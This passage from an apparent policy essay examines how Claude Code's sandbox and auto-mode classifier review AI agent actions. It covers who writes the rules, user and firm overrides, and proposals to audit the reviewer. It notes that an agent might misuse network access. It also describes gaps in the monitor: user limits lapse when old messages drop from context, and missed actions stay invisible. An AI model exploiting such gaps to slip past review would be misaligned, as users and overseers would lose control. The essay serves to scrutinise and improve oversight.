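Sandboxes are also inconvenient. Anthropic describes them as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure access for each new task. If an agent needs the internet to install software, the user has to open a route out of the sandbox, and the agent might misuse it. Claude Code reduces this problem by combining a sandbox with a classifier. Commands in the sandbox have no network access by default. According to Anthropic, in auto mode the agent lists the sites a command needs, and the classifier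 decides whether to open them for that command only.

Giving the physiotherapist's assistant a separate mailbox for appointments would work like a sandbox, but she would still need another way to check that it sent the right appointment to the right patient.

### Who sets the reviewer's rules

Automated review moves authority from users to the supplier. Anthropic writes the built-in rules, decides how many safe actions to block in order to stop one more harmful one, and can change both in an update. The user bears most of the loss if the reviewer makes a mistake.

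A single set of rules also can't suit everyone. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. As the pragmatic reviewer, it labeled 87 actions safe, and as the cautious one, only 45. These were simulated opinions, but if real users differ even half as much, any default will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Auto mode is more open than the hidden reviewer that Michael and Roesner suspected in the Claude chatbot. Anthropic lets users print the built-in rules, add their own or replace whole lists. Users can also see which actions were blocked and let the agent retry them. Firms can add rules that employees can't remove, but an employee's own exception can override the firm's ordinary blocks. To set a fixed limit, a firm has to use a deny rule, which applies before the classifier evaluates the action.

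But users can't predict exactly what the classifier will do from its rules, because the rules are in ordinary language and a model interprets them. In most sessions, when the classifier blocks an action, users see only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", with no explanation. Limits that a user states in conversation can also stop applying. If she tells the agent not to upload anything, the classifier enforces this only while it can still see her message, and the software may drop old messages from a long session.

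Users also see what the reviewer blocked but not what it missed, so they may think it is too strict when it is too lax. Firms could measure the catch rate by planting harmless test actions, as they could with human reviewers, but individual users can't realistically do that. Anthropic could let independent researchers test each new version on a random sample of real actions and publish the catch rate and the rate of wrongful refusals. It could also publish how many people have changed the rules or switched back to manual approval since August, which would show whether users are making a choice or keeping the default.
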